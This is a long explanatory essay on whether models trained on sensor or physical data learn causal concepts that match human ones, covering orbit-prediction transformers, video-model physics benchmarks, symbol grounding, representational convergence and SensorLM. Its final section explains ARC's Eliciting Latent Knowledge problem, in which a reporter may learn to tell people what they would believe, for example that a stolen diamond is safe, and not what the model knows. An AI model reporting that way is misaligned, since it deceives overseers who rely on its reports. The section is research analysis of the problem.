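The acceleration points toward the Sun and has size GM/r², where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass and r is the distance. In these units GM is about 39.48. The first coordinate is 2 − 0.99803 − 39.48 × 0.0001, or 0.99802, and the second is 0.06279. The two forecasts differ by at most 0.00001 astronomical units, so accuracy is no reason to prefer either method.

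Suppose half the Sun's mass vanished. The fitted curve still predicts that Earth will return to the same place a year later. Under Newton's law, a planet escapes its sun if its speed reaches √(2GM/r). For the full Sun this is 8.89 units a year, and Earth moves at 6.28, so it stays in orbit. With half the mass, the escape speed falls to 6.28, exactly Earth's speed, so Earth leaves for good.

### The inductive bias probe

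In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict planets' positions, as Kepler did, would learn something like Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the coordinates of every body at intervals of a week or six months. They sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, much as in the heart-rate example, and trained a 109-million-parameter network to predict the next token. On solar systems outside its training data, the network's forecasts explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position.

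The network outputs only coordinates, so nobody can simply ask it about gravity. Vafa and colleagues instead looked at how it learns a new task from very few examples. Countless rules fit a handful of examples, so any learner has to favour some rules over others, and researchers call this preference its inductive bias. A network that represents orbits in Newton's terms should favour rules that depend on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. Together these quantities make up the Newtonian state. The probe has five steps:

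1. Build 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. The inputs are orbits, and the answers are a weighted sum of the numbers in the Newtonian state, with different random weights in each dataset.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the pretrained network on each dataset.
3. Give all 100 copies the same new orbits and record their answers.
4. For each pair of orbits, measure how similar the answers are across the copies.
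5. Repeat the procedure with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input, and compare the results.

The similarity of two orbits xᵢ and xⱼ in step 4 is:

I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = − average over datasets D of (m_D(xᵢ) − m_D(xⱼ))²

Here m_D(x) is the answer for orbit x from the copy trained on dataset D. A value near zero means the copies treat the two orbits alike. If the network extrapolates from the Newtonian state, it should treat a pair alike whenever the oracle does. Instead, it often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

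Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on about 9,000 simulated systems to predict the strength of the Sun's pull. They applied symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. The search found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, with no dependence on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

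The comparison with the oracle is somewhat unfair, because the orbits contain almost no information about the planets' masses. A planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same path whatever its mass, so the transformer could not have inferred the mass, which the oracle was given. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two true force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so that only distance still varied along the orbit. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where both bodies visibly move. The formula from that transformer, m₁/eʳ, was still wrong. Missing information about mass therefore probably explains only part of the failure.

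A network can forecast orbits well and still get the force badly wrong, partly because its training required only the next position, not the force. The board game Othello shows the same effect more clearly. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves, and the networks' top predictions were legal moves more than 99 percent of the time. But two different boards can allow the same legal moves, and the networks tended to treat such boards alike. When a network had to reconstruct the board, it often got some pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. It had learned as much about the board as next-move prediction required. The same limit applied in the example of the woman who ran for her train, because her reason for running made no difference to the next heart-rate reading.

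Pretraining still helped. For example, it raised a transformer's accuracy from 75 to 96 percent at judging which player had more pieces. So a network can learn a good deal about the underlying state without consistently using what it has learned.

Training on text about physics doesn't guarantee a better result either. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's coordinates and ten force values, not labelled as forces, and asked them to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor, although Newton's law had certainly appeared many times in all three models' training data. Current models might do better.

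### How a network came to represent the force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the network's design and found three changes that produced a much better representation of the force.

Liu and colleagues first changed how the network receives positions, replacing the 7,000 bins with coordinates given as ordinary continuous numbers. With bins, the network starts with no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, and has to learn the layout of space from data. They checked how well the network released by Vafa's team had learned this layout, using a linear probe, which fits a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers to a known quantity. The probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. A network with such imprecise coordinates can't compute distances accurately, and it needs distances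 to compute the force.

Continuous coordinates also let small errors build up as the network forecast from its own forecasts, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew away. The second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a well-chosen amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every training set size.

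The network still did not represent the force precisely until the third change, which reduced its context from 100 past positions to two. The table gives approximate R² values from linear probes.

| | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Long-range forecasts | Less accurate | More accurate |

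With a long context, the network learned Kepler's solution, which gave more accurate forecasts than Newton's method even though it represents the cause less well. An ellipse fitted to 100 points averages out the noise, whereas Newton's method depends entirely on the last two points and accumulates errors.

Of these changes, continuous coordinates and noise are general choices that would suit most physical measurements, but the two-position limit comes much closer to building in the answer. Liu and colleagues chose it because they knew that Newton's law is a second-order equation, in which the last two positions determine the next. In the formula for Earth's next position, everything except the acceleration is simple arithmetic on those two positions, so a network that predicts accurately from them almost has to compute the acceleration. Every planet in this dataset also orbits an identical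 sun, so acceleration stands in for force. The network did learn from the data how the pull weakens with distance, without being given the inverse-square rule. But the researchers chose the form of the law, which was arguably a large part of Newton's discovery.

The evidence also differs in kind from Vafa's. A linear probe can show that a network contains information about the force, but not that the network would use that information on a new task. We don't know whether the two-position network would pass the inductive bias probe, or how it would handle a heavier sun.

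For most sensor data, nobody knows the equivalent of the two-position rule. Heart rate can depend on a coffee an hour ago or a pill at breakfast, so a model given only the last two readings would miss these causes. Developers also usually choose the settings with the lowest forecasting error. In the orbit experiment, they would have chosen the 100-position network, which learned Kepler's solution.

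### Why recordings often can't settle the cause

Better design can't help if the data is equally consistent with two explanations. A block sliding across a level table slows down at a rate of μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravity. On Earth, with μ at 0.3, the rate is 0.3 × 9.81, or 2.94 metres per second squared. On a planet with half the gravity and twice the friction, it is also 2.94. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the motion reveals only the product of μ and g. More videos of sliding blocks would not separate them, but dropping the block would, because friction with the table doesn't affect its fall.

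Correlations between two sensors cause a similar problem. Suppose that air pressure falls on 20 days out of 100, a barometer's needle falls with it each time, and a storm follows on 15 of those days and on no others. A model trained on the needle and the storms learns that a low needle means a 75 percent chance of a storm. The records fit the true explanation, that low pressure causes both, but they fit equally well the false explanation that the needle causes storms. If somebody pushed the needle down on randomly chosen days, storms would follow on 75 percent of those days if the needle caused them, but on only 15 percent, the overall rate, if pressure did. Statisticians write the observed probability as P(storm | needle low) and the probability after an intervention as P(storm | do(needle low)). Training on passive records teaches a model the observed probability, but anyone who wants to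 act on a prediction usually needs the probability after an intervention.

Passive data can still settle a causal question if it happens to include the right accident. A day when the barometer sticks is much like a deliberate intervention, and a video of the block sliding off the table shows gravity acting alone. But such accidents may be rare, and a model may then give them too little weight.

Recorded actions are more dependable because they show when someone changed one thing. If a log includes every push on a barometer's needle, a model can learn by ordinary prediction that pushes don't bring storms. Likewise, a model can learn more about causes from a robot's camera footage if it also has the robot's motor commands. This works only if the actions weren't chosen in response to something that also affects the outcome. Patients who receive a strong drug may die more often because doctors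 give it to sicker people, and automatic controllers distort records in a similar way. Random or deliberately varied actions avoid the problem, but most archives of sensor data contain few of them.

### Physics tests of video models

Video generators are the closest thing to a large-scale test of what a model learns about physics from recordings. They train on huge amounts of camera footage, though usually with captions. One of the first broad tests, *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), found signs that a model might learn some principles from observation alone, but it also found large gaps. Newer tests mostly measure the motion in the generated videos, and the models still do poorly.

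Motion in a video is hard to measure because the video carries no units. A ball that falls slowly could be a large ball far away, or the clip could be in slow motion. In *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) first measured falls from known heights in videos from six generators. Average gravity was between 1.5 and 2.3 metres per second squared, compared with 9.81 on Earth. They then sped up each model's clips by a constant factor, which brought the averages close to the right value, but individual clips from Google's Veo 3 still ranged from 1.3 to 29.

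They then generated videos of two balls dropped together from different heights. Real balls take 0.90 seconds to fall four metres and 0.45 seconds to fall one, and this ratio of two holds for any frame rate, scale or strength of gravity. Most of the generators got such ratios wrong, so slow motion can't be the whole explanation. Larger versions did no better than smaller ones.

Extra training on just 100 clips of a single falling ball raised one model's average gravity from 1.81 to 6.43. It also improved scenes with two balls and scenes with slopes, neither of which were in the clips. Thozhiyoor's team suspects that the model already had much of the relevant knowledge but weighted it badly, perhaps because web video contains so much slow motion. If that is right, data from calibrated sensors might work better than video, because it includes units and a sampling rate.

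The same group extended the paired method to eight phenomena, including friction, pendulums and springs. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, compared two quantities a and b that should be equal in each scene, and for most phenomena computed:

score = 1 − |a − b| / (|a| + |b|)

None of six generators averaged above 0.42, although all scored around 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality. A score of 0.42 on a single scene would mean that one quantity was nearly four times the other. Of four models that describe video instead of generating it, the best spotted violations of these relationships 67 percent of the time, and most performed close to chance.

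How well video generators reproduce physics depends heavily on the phenomenon. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight generators on 40 tasks from mechanics, optics, fluids, heat and electromagnetism. The best, Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76 out of 100. All eight scored above 93 on water settling to the same level in connected vessels, but they averaged only 26.61 on free fall, and all scored zero for physics on floating ice melting with a stone inside. The connected vessels are easier partly because a model could reproduce the stable final picture from appearance, while free fall requires the right acceleration throughout. Simple animations with correct physics scored 97.5 on the physics measure, so the measurements mostly work. In *Physion-Eval* (2026), human experts found at least one physical glitch in 83.3 percent of third-person generated videos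 and 93.5 percent of first-person ones.

Rankings of individual models are much less reliable than the overall finding. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited the benchmark from the January 2025 study and corrected 57.6 percent of its samples, which had unclear prompts or irrelevant movement in the reference footage. The order of six models changed considerably. OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 42.8 on the original benchmark in October 2025 but only 12.7 in a later run with the same prompts. Better prompts raised its score to 25.3. A low score can therefore reflect the prompt or a change to the product, as well as a lack of physical knowledge.

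Of these tests, PhysResponse comes closest to the question about causes, because it changes one physical condition at a time and checks whether the video changes correctly. Li and colleagues asked ten generators for the same scenes under different gravity, friction and starting speed. Gravity in the videos had almost no relation to the gravity in the prompt, with rank correlations from −0.13 to 0.16, compared with 0.77 for physically correct videos. When MiniMax-H3, the most accurate model on gravity, was prompted for the Moon's gravity of 1.62 m/s², the motion in one clip matched 11.8 m/s². Measures of visual similarity did not detect these failures. On three of those measures, a "video" that only repeated the first frame beat all ten models.

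Li and colleagues also tested models on pairs of scenes in which a small change reverses the outcome. For example, a book tips a can onto a shelf only if the book slides fast enough. When the prompts described the expected result, the best model got both outcomes right in 42.1 percent of the pairs that could be scored. Without those descriptions, no model got both right in more than 12 percent.

Training on controlled changes improved one model's estimates of gravity and speed. Li and colleagues simulated 72,000 videos that varied gravity, friction and speed, and used some of them to fine-tune one of the weaker models. On types of interaction that were not in its training data, its error in gravity fell from 140.3 percent to between 39.8 and 68.6 percent, depending on the version and the prompt. Its error in speed fell from 93.1 percent to between 13.0 and 16.4 percent. Some of this gain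 could come from seeing more clean physics videos with the numbers stated, rather than from the controlled changes. The test scenes also used familiar objects and the same range of conditions as the training videos. More accurate estimates did not always lead to more accurate predictions of outcomes. With detailed prompts, one fine-tuned version got both outcomes right in 4.8 percent of the reversal pairs, compared with 8.3 percent before fine-tuning.

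## Would a sensor-trained model's concepts match human concepts?

A sensor-trained model's concepts would probably match human concepts only in part. The model would likely separate broad categories that people do, such as sleeping and running, because this helps it predict the next reading. There is much less evidence that it would share finer distinctions, and it would have no words for any of them unless somebody supplied them. Both gaps matter when someone wants to ask the model a question. A nurse who asks whether a patient is in pain needs the model to contain something that corresponds to pain, and needs a reliable way to find it.

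### Words without contact, contact without words

Philosophers have mostly worried about the opposite case, a machine that has only words. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how symbols could mean anything to a computer that only manipulates them according to their shapes, when their meanings are in its users' heads. He compared this to learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines every Chinese word with more Chinese words. Each entry leads only to other entries, so the learner never finds out what any word refers to. Grounding is the missing connection between a word, such as the one for "horse", and the thing it refers to.

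*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains Harnad's proposed solution to the problem. He suggested that a system's senses could ground a small set of basic words by letting it tell inputs apart and identify them. The system could then build the rest of its language from those words. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description.

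In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who study computational linguistics, applied a related argument to language models. They defined meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what its speaker intends to communicate. They argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn this relation. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually cuts in and impersonates one of them. It handles small talk well, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it cannot send a useful reply.

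The bear example is weaker now that chatbots give sensible advice about bears. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller's argument, which was about understanding, because a model could produce good advice by drawing on what people have already written about bears. But it does show that form alone carries more usable information than the octopus story suggests. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) reports that in 2024 Harnad still held that language models don't understand language, though he admitted that it is unclear how they perform so well.

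A more direct reply is that text is already connected to the world. People see bears and then write about them, so the patterns in text are partly caused by bears. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that the right patterns of co-occurrence, caused in the right way, may be all that grounding requires. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues instead that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it, because human writers did the grounding for them. The two papers agree on most of the facts but differ over whether a connection to the world that comes through human writers counts as the model's own.

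*A Categorical Analysis* also distinguishes three meanings of grounding. Causal grounding requires a reliable channel from an event to the model's internal state. The watch model from the earlier example has strong causal grounding, since every heartbeat changes its readings. Perceptual grounding involves sensing the world while acting in it. The watch model has half of this, because it receives signals but doesn't act. Social grounding comes from taking part in a community that gives and asks for reasons, and the watch model has none. A language model is in nearly the opposite position, because its training data contains a great deal of people giving reasons but it has only an indirect channel to heartbeats.

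Adding sensors wouldn't necessarily convince a philosopher that a model understands anything. The best-known sceptic, John Searle, imagined a man in a closed room who answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook, without understanding any of them. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) notes that in Searle's view the whole system still wouldn't understand Chinese if someone added cameras and microphones. For people using a sensor model, it matters more whether the model groups the same events together as they do than whether it really understands running. If the groupings match, someone can label a group "running" and expect the label to fit new cases, but otherwise the label will fit the examples used to assign it and be wrong elsewhere.

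### Testing whether models converge

One influential idea implies that a sensor-trained model's concepts should eventually match human ones. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow and train on more data. The kind of data shouldn't matter much in the long run. A photograph of a bear and a sentence about it both come from the same bear, so a model that gets very good at predicting either should end up representing the bear. If this held for all kinds of data, a model trained on enough heart rates and vibrations would arrive at much the same concepts as one trained on text.

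Nobody can compare two networks number by number, because each arranges its internal numbers in its own way. Huh's team instead asked whether two networks agree about which items are similar. Give both networks the same n items, one as pictures and the other as captions. For each item, list the k items that each network places closest to it, and count how many appear on both lists:

overlap = average over items i of |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

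A(i) and B(i) are the two lists for item i. Researchers call this measure mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. It is 1 if the two lists contain the same items for every i, and k/(n − 1) on average if the lists are unrelated.

Suppose a watch model encodes six hours from one person's month using the heart-rate trace, and a language model encodes the same hours using the person's diary. Each hour's two nearest neighbours in each model might be as follows.

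| Hour | Nearest by watch | Nearest by diary | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running for a train | Park jog, spin class | Job interview, park jog | 1 of 2 |
| Park jog | Running for a train, spin class | Spin class, running for a train | 2 of 2 |
| Spin class | Park jog, running for a train | Park jog, running for a train | 2 of 2 |
| Job interview | Exam, nap | Exam, running for a train | 1 of 2 |
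| Exam | Job interview, nap | Job interview, running for a train | 1 of 2 |
| Nap | Exam, job interview | Spin class, park jog | 0 of 2 |

The lists share 7 of 12 places, an overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.4 expected by chance. In the watch data, the run for the train belongs with exercise, while in the diary it belongs partly with occasions when being late would be a disaster.

With ten thousand more hours to choose from, the watch model will find other three-minute sprints from a standing start, and the language model will find other broken promises. Each model's matches will be better than before, but the two sets will have less in common. When there were only six hours, the two models agreed about the park jog partly because neither had a closer match.

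In *Back into Plato's Cave* (April 2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues found this effect on a large scale. Huh's team had used 1,024 pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia, with k set to 10. Koepke's team repeated the test with the same 1,024 items as queries but far more candidates for neighbours. The overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 with the original 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. For the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The overlap held up much better between models that handle the same kind of data, with values between 0.35 and 0.62.

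An overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level, so the models share something. When Koepke and colleagues kept k at one percent of the collection as the collection grew, the overlap stayed stable. They conclude that image and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the items within a category differently. A language model might put a photograph of a car next to other cars of the same make, while an image model might put it next to cars at the same angle. Tests on collections of up to 100,000 items, with video and audio in place of images, showed the same pattern.

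They also checked whether short captions limited agreement by leaving out details that the image model picks up. Longer captions raised agreement, but it levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement between two image models. On a measure that compares the full ordering of similarities, agreement between image and language models was only 51 to 58 percent of that between two image models. Better language models also helped less than Huh's team had predicted. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent models don't follow the trend that older ones suggested.

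### The case for the hypothesis

The best defence of the hypothesis is that the larger test required agreement at a finer scale. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that when k is fixed at 10, the tenth neighbour is closer in a bigger collection, so the test compares the models over shorter distances. Two maps of Europe can show the same borders between countries but differ on which houses in a village are neighbours. In their test, the median overlap for 15 pairs of vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384, but it stayed nearly stable when they kept k in proportion to the collection. They conclude that the collapse comes at least partly from the change of scale and so doesn't undermine the agreement that Huh's team found.

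That is a fair point about the original result, but other figures in the same study limit its force. The slopes that Shi and colleagues report imply that a 64-fold increase in the collection leaves a typical vision and language pair with about 9 percent of its original overlap. Two vision models keep about 42 percent, and two copies of one language model, trained from different random starting points, keep about 96 percent. A finer scale therefore reveals existing disagreement rather than creating it, and there is much more disagreement between vision and language models than between the two language models. Both teams' data are consistent with this, and their dispute is largely over how much agreement counts as convergence.

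Koepke and colleagues acknowledge that Huh's team expected less agreement where two kinds of data carry different information, a qualification that people who cite the hypothesis often leave out. This exception is large for sensors, because a heart-rate trace shares very little content with a diary entry, while a photograph shares a lot with a good caption.

Other studies disagree about which aspects of similarity are artefacts of measurement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffled the captions so that none matched its image and found that larger networks still got higher scores on several standard measures. After they corrected for this, the apparent convergence on overall layout largely disappeared, but agreement about which items are near each other remained. Shi and colleagues showed that the correction can produce part of this contrast,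 because researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers, and the correction then penalises some larger models too heavily. They consider it an open question whether models converge on overall layout.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found agreement about a network of links that connects the whole collection, but much less about the links' lengths. When Shi and colleagues examined such networks, about 88 percent of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this agreement, too, is mostly local.

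Nearly all of this evidence concerns pictures and text that people chose to make. People photograph things they have names for and put them in the middle of the frame. A vibration log has no such bias toward human concepts, so agreement with language is likely to be lower there. The evidence is also thin for models that predict the results of actions, which would matter for robots. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the extension to such models as largely unexplored.

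### Time series are further from text than pictures are

In *Time Series, Vision, and Language*, Yashwante and Yu (2026) report the closest test on sensor-like data. They grouped 26 pretrained networks, including versions of Chronos, into 34 combinations of one time-series model, one image model and one language model. Each combination received the same series in three forms: the numbers, a line plot and a written description.

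Before any further training, the representations from different kinds of model were nearly orthogonal (at an angle close to 90 degrees). Yashwante and Yu take this as evidence that convergence doesn't happen without explicit coupling. The angle alone is weak evidence for that, because two networks could have identical concepts and still have nearly orthogonal representations. Rotating all of one network's representations at random, for example, would preserve every distance between items but make the new representations nearly orthogonal to the old ones. Nearest-neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem, since rotation leaves the neighbours unchanged.

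The comparison after further training is more informative. Yashwante and Yu left the pretrained networks as they were and trained small additional networks to map all three kinds of representation into one shared space. The training method, called contrastive learning, rewards the system for placing a series close to its own description and far from the others. For series i and its description i in a batch, the loss is:

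loss = −ln [ exp(sim(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(i, j)/τ) ]

Here sim(i, j) is the similarity between series i and description j, and τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near misses from good matches. Suppose τ is 0.5 and a series has a similarity of 0.8 to its own description and 0.2 and 0.1 to two others. The fraction is 4.95 / (4.95 + 1.49 + 1.22), or 0.65, and the loss is 0.44. The loss is the same as in next-token prediction, except that the model chooses among descriptions instead of words.

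The table shows the averages over a representative group of combinations. The margin is how much more similar matching items were than mismatched ones.

| Pair | Similarity margin | Nearest-neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Time series and plots | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Plots and text | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Time series and text | 0.57 | 0.08 |

Time series aligned better with images than with text, but the images were plots of the same series. A plot shows the same numbers in another format, so the result doesn't show that a heart-rate model has much in common with a model of photographs. Even with this advantage, and after training to match the series with their plots, the neighbour lists overlapped by only 13 percent.

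The captions in the main dataset were also unusually easy to match to the time series, because they describe the curve's shape, including its trends, phases and summary statistics. Training on captions with twice as much information made almost no difference. Yashwante and Yu then used heart recordings paired with clinical reports, in which doctors interpret the recording rather than describe its shape. Alignment with text became clearly worse, although alignment with plots often improved. The reports were also shorter and less informative, which could explain part of the drop. Still, the weaker match matters because a diagnosis is much closer than "rises, then levels off" to the kind of concept people would want a sensor model to share.

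### SensorLM and the limits of automatic captions

Developers can try to add words to sensor models that lack them, but few readings are paired with text because people don't usually describe their own sensor data. In *SensorLM*, Zhang, Ayush and colleagues (2025) had a program write captions for the readings. They used 59.7 million hours of data from more than 103,000 people who wore Google's watches and fitness bands, and divided it into days with 26 measures for each minute.

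The program writes captions at three levels by filling in sentence templates, with some variation in wording. Statistical captions give the average, maximum, minimum and spread of each measure. Structural captions describe the shape of the data, such as a steady rise or a sudden spike. Semantic captions name activities and periods of sleep with their start and end times, and include any mood the wearer logged. One example from the paper reads "Observed Outdoor Bike activity from minute 550 to 561", and another records a mood logged as frustrated at minute 1,110.

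Zhang and colleagues built SensorLM by training a sensor network and a text network together, using a contrastive loss much like the one above and a second loss that trains the system to write the caption from the readings. To recognise an activity without labelled examples, SensorLM encodes the names of the candidate activities and picks the one whose encoding is closest to that of the readings. With 20 activities to choose from, its AUC was 0.84. Its average accuracy across the activities was only 31 percent, though guessing would give 5 percent. Two general language models from Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3, did little better than chance when given the readings as a table, but both are now old.

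An experiment with different captions shows where the words get their meaning. The figures are AUC scores for activity recognition.

| Captions in training | Matching readings to activity names | Classifier trained on labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical only | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Structural only | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Semantic only | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Structural and semantic | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.66 | 0.86 |

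When trained only on statistical or structural captions, SensorLM could not match sensor readings to activity names at all. Its representations still separated the activities to a useful degree, since a simple classifier could tell them apart once it had labelled examples. The model had partly learned the distinction between cycling and swimming but could not connect it to the words. Activity labels supplied that connection, which accurate descriptions of heart rate across millions of hours of data had not.

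The program's statistical and structural captions only restate the sensor readings, so they add vocabulary but no information about what was going on. Only the semantic captions add outside information, which comes from activity records and logged moods. For the woman who ran for her train, the program could write that her heart rate rose sharply from minute 491 to minute 494, and perhaps that she went for a run, but not why she ran. If she had logged her mood as frustrated, that would be the only human judgement in the caption.

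SensorLM's caption-matching results are impressive, but they mostly measure how well it has learned the program's way of describing a day. Given a day of readings and 5,000 captions, it ranked the correct caption first 98 percent of the time. The program wrote all the captions and gave exact times for most events, so few days would have had similar captions.

SensorLM shows some ability to go beyond its labels. In one experiment it recognised activities missing from its training data, and did best on those that resembled a familiar activity, as snowboarding resembles skiing. The text network probably helped by placing the words "snowboarding" and "skiing" close together. The model was weaker on broader concepts, with an AUC of 0.61 for telling activities that involve moving around from stationary ones and 0.64 for sorting activities by environment. A person who knew the 20 activities could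 do both immediately, so the model's concepts seem tied more to particular patterns of readings than to what the activities have in common.

### When the model has information that the sensors don't show

Attaching words to a sensor model is harder still when people can't check the answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems safe, describes the problem with an imaginary vault. The vault contains a diamond, a camera, and many devices for stopping thieves. An AI system controls the devices. Its core is a predictor that uses recent camera footage and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The actions are too complicated for people to follow, but people can judge whether the predicted footage looks good. The system then carries out the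 plan whose predicted footage looks best.

Some plans produce good footage and a bad outcome. A thief could replace the diamond with a fake, or fix a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. To predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond once the picture is in place, the predictor has to account for the picture in some way. So its internal numbers contain information about the theft that is missing from the footage. ARC calls this latent knowledge, and the problem is to get the model to report it. Extra cameras would help, but a system that searches for good-looking footage may also find plans that fool those.

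Developers could add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal numbers to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer, and hope that it gives true answers in harder cases. Christiano and colleagues point out that at least two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator answers with what it predicts a person would believe after watching the footage.

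In the simple cases, people's beliefs are correct, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. When some labels are wrong, the simulator has the lower loss. Suppose people label a thousand cases and get ten wrong. A perfect human simulator matches all thousand labels, while a perfect direct translator matches 990. Their most dangerous disagreement occurs when the picture is in front of the lens, because the simulator then answers that the diamond is safe.

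Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get better training data. In one, the people who answer the questions also plan the thefts, so they know about tricks an observer would miss. This rules out a reporter that copies an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an extremely careful observer, who would catch every trick a human could think of but miss the rest. In another, AI assistants help people learn more about the world, which expands the set of tricks they understand. But the predictor could stay ahead, because training a network to predict may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than explaining that knowledge to people.

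A third proposal is that people adopt the best available predictive model as their own picture of the world and use it to answer the questions. This fails if the best model has nothing that corresponds to a diamond. The problem is called ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things and categories a model uses to describe the world. People might think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country, while the predictor stores what is at each point in space. A short program could bridge that mismatch by finding the points where the diamond is and looking up which place they belong to. But whoever writes the program needs to know that the model works with points in space and how it represents a diamond at one of them.

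Christiano and colleagues worry more about messy mismatches, in which the predictor's categories have no short explanation in human terms and are neither more detailed nor more general than human ones. Someone would still have to find the right translation, and they couldn't identify it by checking for agreement with human answers, because the human simulator agrees with those answers too.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later ran a contest for solutions. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but found a possible counterexample to every main family of proposals. One family relied on continuity. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt, until the movement falls between two frames and the footage no longer shows it. A direct translator would answer almost identically about the last visible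 attempt and the first invisible one, while a human simulator would suddenly switch from "stolen" to "safe". Developers could therefore penalise sudden switches. But a predictor might store its information in something like sentences, where adding the equivalent of "not" barely changes the model's internal state but describes a very different world. A direct translator's answers would then jump as well.

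These are worst-case arguments. ARC rejects a method if it can describe any plausible model, however unlikely, that defeats the method, so the counterexamples don't show that the methods would usually fail. The arguments also assume that the predictor has the information, and the orbital experiments give some reason to doubt this for current networks.

Still, the setup fits a sensor-trained model closely. Suppose a health insurer gives discounts for walking, and some customers fasten their watches to their dogs. A model that predicts the next readings well would probably represent days with the watch on the dog differently from other days, because a dog moves differently from its owner. If the insurer trains a reporter on labels from staff who look only at step counts, the reporter may learn to answer "long walk" in both cases, and the insurer could miss the information about the dog even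 though the model contains it.

If sensor models and people share broad categories, simple labels such as "walking" or "sleeping" should usually carry over to new cases. The overlap tests suggest that questions about tampering would be harder, because models trained on different kinds of data agreed least on fine distinctions within a category. Recognizing tampering requires such a distinction, since the aim is to make a false reading look like an ordinary one.

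Training the predictor on human text as well would probably reduce the mismatch, because the predictor would then have internal counterparts for words like "diamond" and "stolen". But the text would also teach it a lot about what people believe and how they are fooled, which is the information a human simulator needs. A predictor trained only on sensors has much less of this information, though its reporter could still fail in a cruder way, by learning to answer from whatever the predicted footage shows.

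## What happens when sensor data is combined with text?

Training a model on text and sensor data together does little harm to its language ability, as long as the developer doesn't reduce the amount of text. Adding sensor data after a language model has been trained can erase much of that ability, though there are remedies. Most of the evidence comes from images, video and robot movements, which have more in common with language than a heart-rate trace does.

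### Training on text and video from scratch

Most models that handle both text and images started out as language models, so it is hard to tell what they learned from the images. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by starting from random weights. Their network learns text by next-token prediction. For video, a separate network called an encoder first turns each frame into a set of numbers, and the main network learns to recover those numbers from noise. For a clean value z, a random noise value ε and a mixing level t between 0 and 1, it receives:

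mixture = (1 − t) × ε + t × z

The model then predicts z − ε, the change that would turn the noise into the clean value. If z is 2 and ε is −1, the right answer is 3, and a prediction of 2.6 gives a squared error of 0.16. Training minimises the text loss plus three times the average of these errors, so one network has to learn both tasks.

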